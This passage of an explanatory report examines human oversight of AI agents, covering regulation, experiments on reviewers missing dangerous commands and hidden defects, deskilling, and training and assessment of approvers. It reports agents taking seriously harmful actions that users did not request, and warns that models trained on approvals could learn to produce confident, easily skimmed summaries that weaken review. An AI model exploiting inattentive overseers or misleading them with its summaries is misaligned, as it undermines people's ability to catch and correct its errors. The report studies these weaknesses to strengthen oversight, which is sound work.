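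Articles 14 and 26(2) are more demanding, and the guide lists no amendment to either. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". This last requirement is particularly important for agents, because half-finished actions can continue to have effects after the software stops.

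Articles 14 and 26(2) divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer. A provider meets part of its duty under Article 14 by supplying a stop button. The deployer must assign someone who knows when to press it and has permission to do so. Article 26(2) requires authority and support as well as competence, so an employer could not comply just by training a clerk who has no power to refuse.

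The date when the later duties start to apply depends on what an agent is used for. Duties for agents used in the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to credit, apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrowed this second group, so AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

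The invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system, but it could become one if the company also had it assess whether individual customers were creditworthy. The person who sets its limits should know that adding one task could bring new legal duties.

### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. The document is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to develop or deploy agents in financial services.

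According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and which controls they need both in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, adds that senior managers answer for the models in their own area. A manager would struggle to do so without some of the limit-setter's knowledge.

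The FCA also asks firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to, what it may do, and whether to accept payments it orders. An ordinary manufacturer that uses the invoice agent may not need FCA authorisation, but its bank may start asking these questions. Someone in the accounts department would then have to explain the agent's authority to the bank.

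These expectations are more specific about managers than about the people who review individual actions. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, had complained a year earlier that the requirements for a human in the loop were unclear for agents. It added that human oversight could seem fundamentally at odds with software designed to act by itself. The FCA's answer, as Albu describes it, is to hold firms responsible for having suitable controls. That lets a bank decide where people should step in, but gives it little help in deciding what a competent approver must be able to do.

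### What existing skills frameworks leave out

The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA) is a widely used catalogue of professional computing skills. It describes seven levels of responsibility, from following instructions to setting strategy, and employers use it to write job descriptions. Its ninth version, from 2024, includes incident management, audit, and identity and access management. These skills correspond fairly well to the jobs of the incident responder and the auditor, and to part of the limit-setter's job.

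SFIA is less useful for the approver. It is mainly for people who work with technology, whereas the person best able to recognise a forged invoice may be an accounts clerk with no technical role. It also has no separate skill for approving an agent's actions. A company could combine several entries to describe the job, but it would have to add practical details, such as when to call the supplier.

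The preamble to the EU's amending regulation mentions two other frameworks. The Digital Competence Framework for Citizens (DigComp) covers 21 general competences, including evaluating information and protecting personal data. The 2025 draft of the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education has a domain called "managing AI", which covers choosing which tasks to give to an AI system. This is close to the limit-setter's first decision, but practising it on schoolwork does not teach pupils to read a payment policy.

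The European Union names these two frameworks as examples that the Commission and member states could consider when they support AI literacy, so an employer who follows them has no assurance of meeting Article 4, let alone Article 26(2). They are better suited to teaching all staff the basics than to choosing who may stop an agent.

None of the three frameworks can supply the local knowledge in the role table. An incident responder needs the bank's emergency number and the time of the next payment run. An approver needs to know which supplier contact details the company recorded before it started using the agent. The company has to write these requirements itself and revise them whenever it gives the agent a new tool or changes banks.

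## How well people catch agents' mistakes

An approver can know the right procedure and still approve a forged invoice. Many organisations depend on approvers rarely making such mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Three recent research projects measured how well people do this, but all involved programming or web research, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an accounts clerk would spot a forged invoice.

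### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. As they worked, the agent asked for permission to run commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

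The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
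| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column is relevant to any company that plans to have a person review what an automated check allows. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5 per cent. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier allowed seem to have been harder for people too, so a second check may add less than its own catch rate suggests. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than these testers, who saw everything.

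Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as requests accumulated, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the drop.

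With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6 per cent figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the setting resembles real work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. That is no reason to disbelieve the counts, but the company chose the comparison, which leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused every request would have caught all the dangerous commands. The classifier rarely blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's March tests, but there is no figure for how often the testers did.

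### What users do with real requests

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that nobody reads the requests, although people often cite it as proof. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, but not necessarily because they have spotted a danger.

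Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A large share of users had therefore stopped approving actions one by one before Anthropic changed the default.

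Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

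Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more often. In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported on millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

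Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 per cent, and in 17 per cent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt because they give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live.

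Interrupting also works better for code than for payments, because a bad edit is usually easier to undo.

### Thirty-six programmers and a hidden defect

People answering a permission request have to make a quick decision about one command. When they review finished work, they have more time and evidence, so they might catch more mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people aged 19 to 35, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks that came with the task, so the fault was obvious. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

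The study produced 71 usable results for tasks with a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39 per cent. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a fault once found, so telling people to slow down would not necessarily help. What they did with the time mattered more:

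| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that totalled a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges revealed this. The simplest test that would have exposed the error was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero. Someone checking the invoice agent could do the same with an invoice and a matching credit note. Almost everyone in the study checked something, but many chose a check that the faulty code would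 pass.

Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. These results support choosing approvers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with agents. However, participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. With 36 participants in total, a modest benefit from experience with agents could also have gone undetected.

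An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and two more successes would have tripled it. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, although the difference between the two rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They call the result suggestive, which seems right.

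If the effect is real, a clerk who spots an absurd invoice will check the next one closely, then return to their usual level of care after one good invoice.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. In the second round, more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Part of the gain may be specific to the study, since one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

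Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most overseers see at work, so the 39 per cent may overstate how well they do there. The low stakes may have had the opposite effect, as one participant said they would have checked a serious task more carefully.

### A clearer display and the same missed errors

If people choose the wrong checks, a better interface might direct them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser and lists its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

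In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when they saw a written summary with links to the evidence, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

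For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
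| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements, 37 correct out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that people identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old display. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster, but they did not find more of them, and they became more confident about the errors they missed. With 12 participants, the effects on speed and confidence are also uncertain, and the statistical range for speed includes no improvement.

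The display's tick marks may partly explain the extra confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed it as met. An approval screen for the invoice agent could repeat this mistake by showing "supplier verified" because the agent had reported verifying the supplier. The screen should show a tick only if the supplier database or a person has confirmed the agent's report.

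### Why people miss errors

In the second Microsoft study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. The invoice agent might read the invoice, find the order, compare the two and schedule the payment, but misread the account number. To catch that error, the clerk has to compare the account numbers.

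**Automation bias**, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, is another likely cause. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a decision because they saw it before forming their own view. Approval requests encourage both, because they show people a finished proposal to approve. The studies of coding and web research did not isolate either bias, so a programmer who accepted faulty code may have trusted the agent too much or known too little Python.

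**Faults are rare.** If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves everything is right 999 times, and each good payment makes checking the next one seem less worthwhile. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they examined an AI system's work at first, then became "mindless" once it seemed reliable. Checking less is reasonable for ordinary errors in low-stakes work, but dangerous where a single fraud could cost more than all the time saved is worth. None of the three projects varied how often faults occurred, so they cannot show how much rarity matters.

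Fatigue would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 requests. Turan had to assume this kind of decline in a simulation. But the testers may instead have learned from 50 harmless requests to expect the next one to be harmless. A break helps tired reviewers, while those who approve requests out of habit need to see fewer pointless ones.

**Some people cannot judge the work**, however alert they are. Programmers in the Singapore-led study could use the agent to produce code they did not fully understand. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the tests. Less skilled reviewers found fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident, so a company cannot rely on them to ask for help.

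These experiments still differ from everyday oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise controlled studies in this field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Nobody in the three projects supervised an agent for months in their own job, with their own money or reputation at risk.

### Should people stop approving single actions?

Anthropic argued in its February study that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policymakers should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Its August experiment strengthens the case, because an approval step provides little protection if people stop one dangerous command in seven and half of them have already written rules to avoid being asked. The step may also do harm by giving a company confidence in a control that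 barely works.

Mitchell and colleagues blame much the same behaviour on how companies have designed and staffed the job. The person approving an agent's actions is usually the user, who wants the task finished but must also check the agent's actions. Users face a stream of requests in an interface built around the agent's own account of its work. Poor results under these conditions do not show how well a rested specialist would do with ten important requests a day and the evidence to judge them.

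Their remedies include:

- asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal;
- asking at high-stakes moments what assumption the approval depends on;
- grouping related actions so that a reviewer can consider them together;
- letting software check whatever needs no judgement;
- giving the decision to someone who does not benefit from approval, and removing targets that reward speed;
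- sharing long or high-stakes work among several people, with enforced breaks.

Research on other kinds of automation supports the proposals, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people overseeing agents. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden defects, even though they had only six tasks, no stream of requests and as much time as they wanted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' careful redesign of the display raised confidence more than accuracy. But the improvement after feedback suggests that people can get much better at the task, perhaps quickly.

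Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays alone are not enough, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no display can relieve the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise that a reviewer lacks. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. A harder problem is that people may dislike their approach. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

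They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later models may then produce more of these summaries, which makes careful review harder still. They argue that this could happen but do not show that it has.

Both sides want software to handle routine requests and people to save their attention for decisions that need it. They disagree about how much a well-supported person adds to those decisions. An experiment could test this by showing the same dangerous actions to ordinary users and to trained reviewers with no stake in the result, while varying the number of harmless requests mixed in.

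No one has run that test yet, but the answer probably depends on where the evidence of a mistake lies. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were recognisable from their text, which suits a classifier. A forged change of bank details can look ordinary, but a clerk can telephone Harrow Paper to check it. Neither the testers nor the classifier had a comparable way to check. A company has good reason to stop asking clerks about every routine payment, but Anthropic's experiment does not justify removing the telephone call.

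The choice of agent also affects how much people have to review, even when the agents are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### Accountability and approval in finance

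In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international standard setter, had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

The FSB's draft guidance followed in June. It acknowledged that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, and that real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as firms use more agents. Another AI agent may have to help with the monitoring, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The draft still called for people to approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

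One of the FSB's case studies shows where approving every item can be practical. A bank's agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. Each rule affects many transactions, so careful review is worth the time, and the reviewers are fraud specialists. The Asian Banker reports that the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent. This is evidence that the arrangement works as a whole, but it doesn't measure how many bad rules the analysts stopped.

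The final guidance, published on 15 October, went further than the draft. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more closely, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Making a senior manager answerable for the invoice agent gives that manager a reason to find out whether the approval gate catches anything, but it does not itself stop a fraudulent payment. A manager who knows only that a clerk approved every change of bank details cannot tell whether the clerk would catch one forgery in seven or six in seven.

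The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

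## How oversight skills are trained and lost

Training can help the clerk who approves the invoice agent's requests catch a larger share of the bad ones. Long use of the agent may lower that share, because the clerk stops doing the work that taught them what a normal invoice looks like.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose skill in industrial plants and aircraft where an automatic system handles normal conditions and a person takes over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only watched the controls for years may handle them like a beginner. Yet that person takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

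The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

The same could happen in an accounts department. A clerk who matched invoices for ten years knows that one supplier, Harrow Paper, never charges for delivery, but a clerk who joins after the agent arrives may only ever see the agent's summaries and so may not learn details like this.

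### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. In its strongest form, the argument is that overseers need to know the work, stay alert and look for evidence, and they keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. An agent takes that work away, so overseers get less practice the longer it is used successfully. As agents improve, they fail less often, and the remaining failures tend to be the unfamiliar ones that demand the most skill. Overseers could therefore become less competent even as the agents get better, and the company might not find out until a serious failure.

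The evidence that overseeing AI makes people worse at it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. Other studies they cite found that people take shortcuts, such as treating fluent text or citations as a sign of accuracy. But people who take shortcuts now may always have taken them. To show a decline, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure their catch rates, and the paper reports no such measurement.

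Even that might not be enough. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill as a difference between two results:

effect on skill = unaided performance after a period of AI assistance − unaided performance if the person had never had assistance

A negative value means deskilling. If a clerk's unaided catch rate rises from 50 to 55 per cent during a year with the agent, but would have reached 65 per cent without it, the effect is −10 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would miss this because the clerk still improved.

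Newcomers face two other risks, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes from deskilling. In never-skilling, a person fails to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. In mis-skilling, a person learns something false from the AI's mistakes. A new clerk who watches the agent accept changed account numbers may conclude that such changes are normal.

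### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, had doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again.

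| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies compared | 795 in the three months before AI arrived; 648 in the three months after, on days when it was off | 1,753 before the doctors used AI; 1,521 after its removal |
| Measure | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | Share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
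| Before | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| After | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Statistically significant change | Yes | No |

The Polish fall of 6 percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a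 skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

With the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before they started using it. Since the AI is supposed to help, the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. Budzyń and two co-authors later called their work "hypothesis-generating".

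The Norwegian result is also inconclusive. For experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a fall of about five percentage points, and some inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is removed.

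Neither study applies directly to overseeing agents. The doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient, while the invoice agent does nearly all the matching, so a clerk could get out of practice faster. But the clerk's skills may also be easier to keep, because a clerk can follow a written procedure for telephoning a supplier, while spotting a small growth in a moving image is a delicate skill. Both studies also tested people working without AI, whereas an approver has to catch the mistakes of an AI system that is running.

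### What people learn when AI does the work

Experiments with programmers come closer to the approver's situation. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand least.

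Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find faults in code. Their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, then searched both for planted faults. On average, they found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written alone, and finished searching it 20 per cent faster. That is a modest advantage in a small study. The paper also cites a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues, which found no major difference in comprehension between those who used AI and those who did not.

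These studies measure how well people understand one piece of work, not whether they lose a skill they already had. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after AI help is removed. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 people worked on 11 problems with or without AI, then on three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was not significant.

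The AI group had probably practised less rather than forgotten how to do fractions, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget them. This fits Bainbridge's explanation. People who had asked the AI for hints solved 76 per cent of the problems, and those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

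### Teaching and practice

Teaching overseers about typical failures is the easiest training to arrange. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching them which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. Bainbridge warned that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will understand little of it and remember less. Overseers will therefore learn more from practice at checking forged invoices than from a talk about them.

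The evidence for practice with feedback is stronger. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed many more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, roughly enough to lift an average performer above 84 per cent of untrained people. In a trial with about 1,000 school pupils, an AI tutor raised scores on maths practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered later unaided exam results by 17 per cent. These skills are very different from overseeing AI agents, but the contrast suggests that the learner should do the work and the AI should comment on it.

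Approvers can practise on seeded faults, which are known errors a trainer has placed in an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting them in live work too, and giving an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited an experiment in which people did worse with computer assistance because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Keeping the faults in a separate practice queue avoids most of this problem. Spreading them over several weeks also makes sense, since one visible failure seems to sharpen attention only briefly.

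Simulators suit events that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so exercises should teach general strategies. For example, an incident responder could practise on a copy of the payment system that is sending money to the wrong account, without knowing whether the cause is a forged invoice, a software fault or a stolen token.

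### Working without the agent, and taking turns

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. This is sensible, but the Polish figures suggest it may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47 per cent, without it. If their skills did decline, doing almost half of their colonoscopies unaided did not prevent it, and one morning a month of unaided work is unlikely to.

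Rotation between tasks mainly helps with attention. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. But a person who has just rotated in doesn't know what has been happening. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An approver who takes over at noon likewise needs to know, for example, that two suppliers reported suspicious emails that morning.

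### Judging before seeing the answer

An interface can make people record their own judgement before it shows them the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed evidence for this and similar techniques. In experiments with single decisions, they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such techniques all failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

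Asking people questions about an agent's plan has not clearly reduced overreliance either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. One group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions. The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changes, not with the group that answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that this technique "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants found the questions about changes more helpful.

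Reflection may achieve little when people have no new information. If an agent proposes changing a supplier's bank details, the screen could hide the proposed account number until the clerk has telephoned the supplier and typed in the number the supplier gave. The clerk would then have independent evidence as well as an independent opinion. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

### Which skills are worth keeping

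Some lost skills may not matter. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, argue that people who hand part of a job to a reliable tool turn their attention to other parts. When AI marks suspected growths, for instance, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only when an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

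In the accounts department, this argument is persuasive for some skills. Clerks no longer need to match invoices quickly, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money if the agent breaks down, and Bainbridge accepts that a simple, cheap shutdown is the obvious answer to a failure. But clerks do need to recognise a suspicious invoice, because their approval is worth little without that ability. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, beginners who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. Good results from the agent can therefore hide its overseer's lack of the old skill.

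Overseers also need skills that the old job never taught. Someone who has graded tests for years, for example, may never have had to decide which ones to leave unread. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. Participants then proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.

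### A programme for the invoice agent's approvers

The accounts manager could combine these methods as follows.

| When | What the clerk does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First month, new clerks only | Matches and checks invoices without the agent | Indirect evidence from students who learned less when AI did the work |
| First day as an approver, two hours | Studies ten past forgeries and agent errors, and checks a similar case after each | Judgement, following Bainbridge's warning about classroom teaching |
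| First four weeks, half an hour twice a week | Decides ten practice requests, of which up to three contain a seeded fault, then learns the answers and which check would have revealed each fault | The best evidence of any part, though from other kinds of work |
| Every change of bank details | Enters the account number obtained by telephone before seeing the agent's | Mixed evidence for judging first; the telephone call is judgement |
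| Every day | Approves for at most two hours at a time, with a ten-minute handover | Judgement |
| Every month, half a day | Processes invoices without the agent, then decides ten more practice requests | Judgement for the unaided work; better evidence for the practice |
| Twice a year, one hour | Deals with a simulated emergency, such as a wrong payment due to leave at 17:00 | Judgement, based on experience in industrial plants |

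The number of faults in each practice session should vary and sometimes be zero, so that clerks don't learn to search until they have found a set number. Feedback should cover the clerk's method as well as the decision. A clerk who rejects a forged invoice because the logo looks blurred has made the right decision for a reason that will fail against a better forgery.

After the first month, the scheduled exercises take each clerk about 50 hours a year. Most of that time is unaided work, which has some of the weakest evidence behind it. If clerks' unaided results stay steady for a year, the manager could shorten the unaided sessions and keep the practice requests.

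## How an overseer's competence can be assessed

The accounts manager can see that a clerk has finished the training programme, but not whether the clerk can now recognise a forged invoice. To find out, someone has to collect evidence of what the clerk does. There are four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | The clerk knows that a new account number calls for a phone call | Whether the clerk makes the call on a busy afternoon |
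| Observed exercise | An incident responder can stop the agent and hold the 17:00 payments | Whether the responder would notice the problem if nobody had announced an exercise |
| Seeded faults in live work | How often the clerk catches known kinds of fault in normal conditions | How the clerk would handle a fraud that nobody thought to imitate |
| Routine work records | What the clerk decided, and how long each decision took | How many bad requests the clerk missed, since nobody knows how many there were |

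Written questions are easy enough to give to everyone, and they can test whether clerks know the procedure, which they must know to follow it. Exercises suit rare emergencies, and seeded faults suit everyday decisions. Work records take very little effort to collect, but they are better for deciding where to look than for judging anyone.

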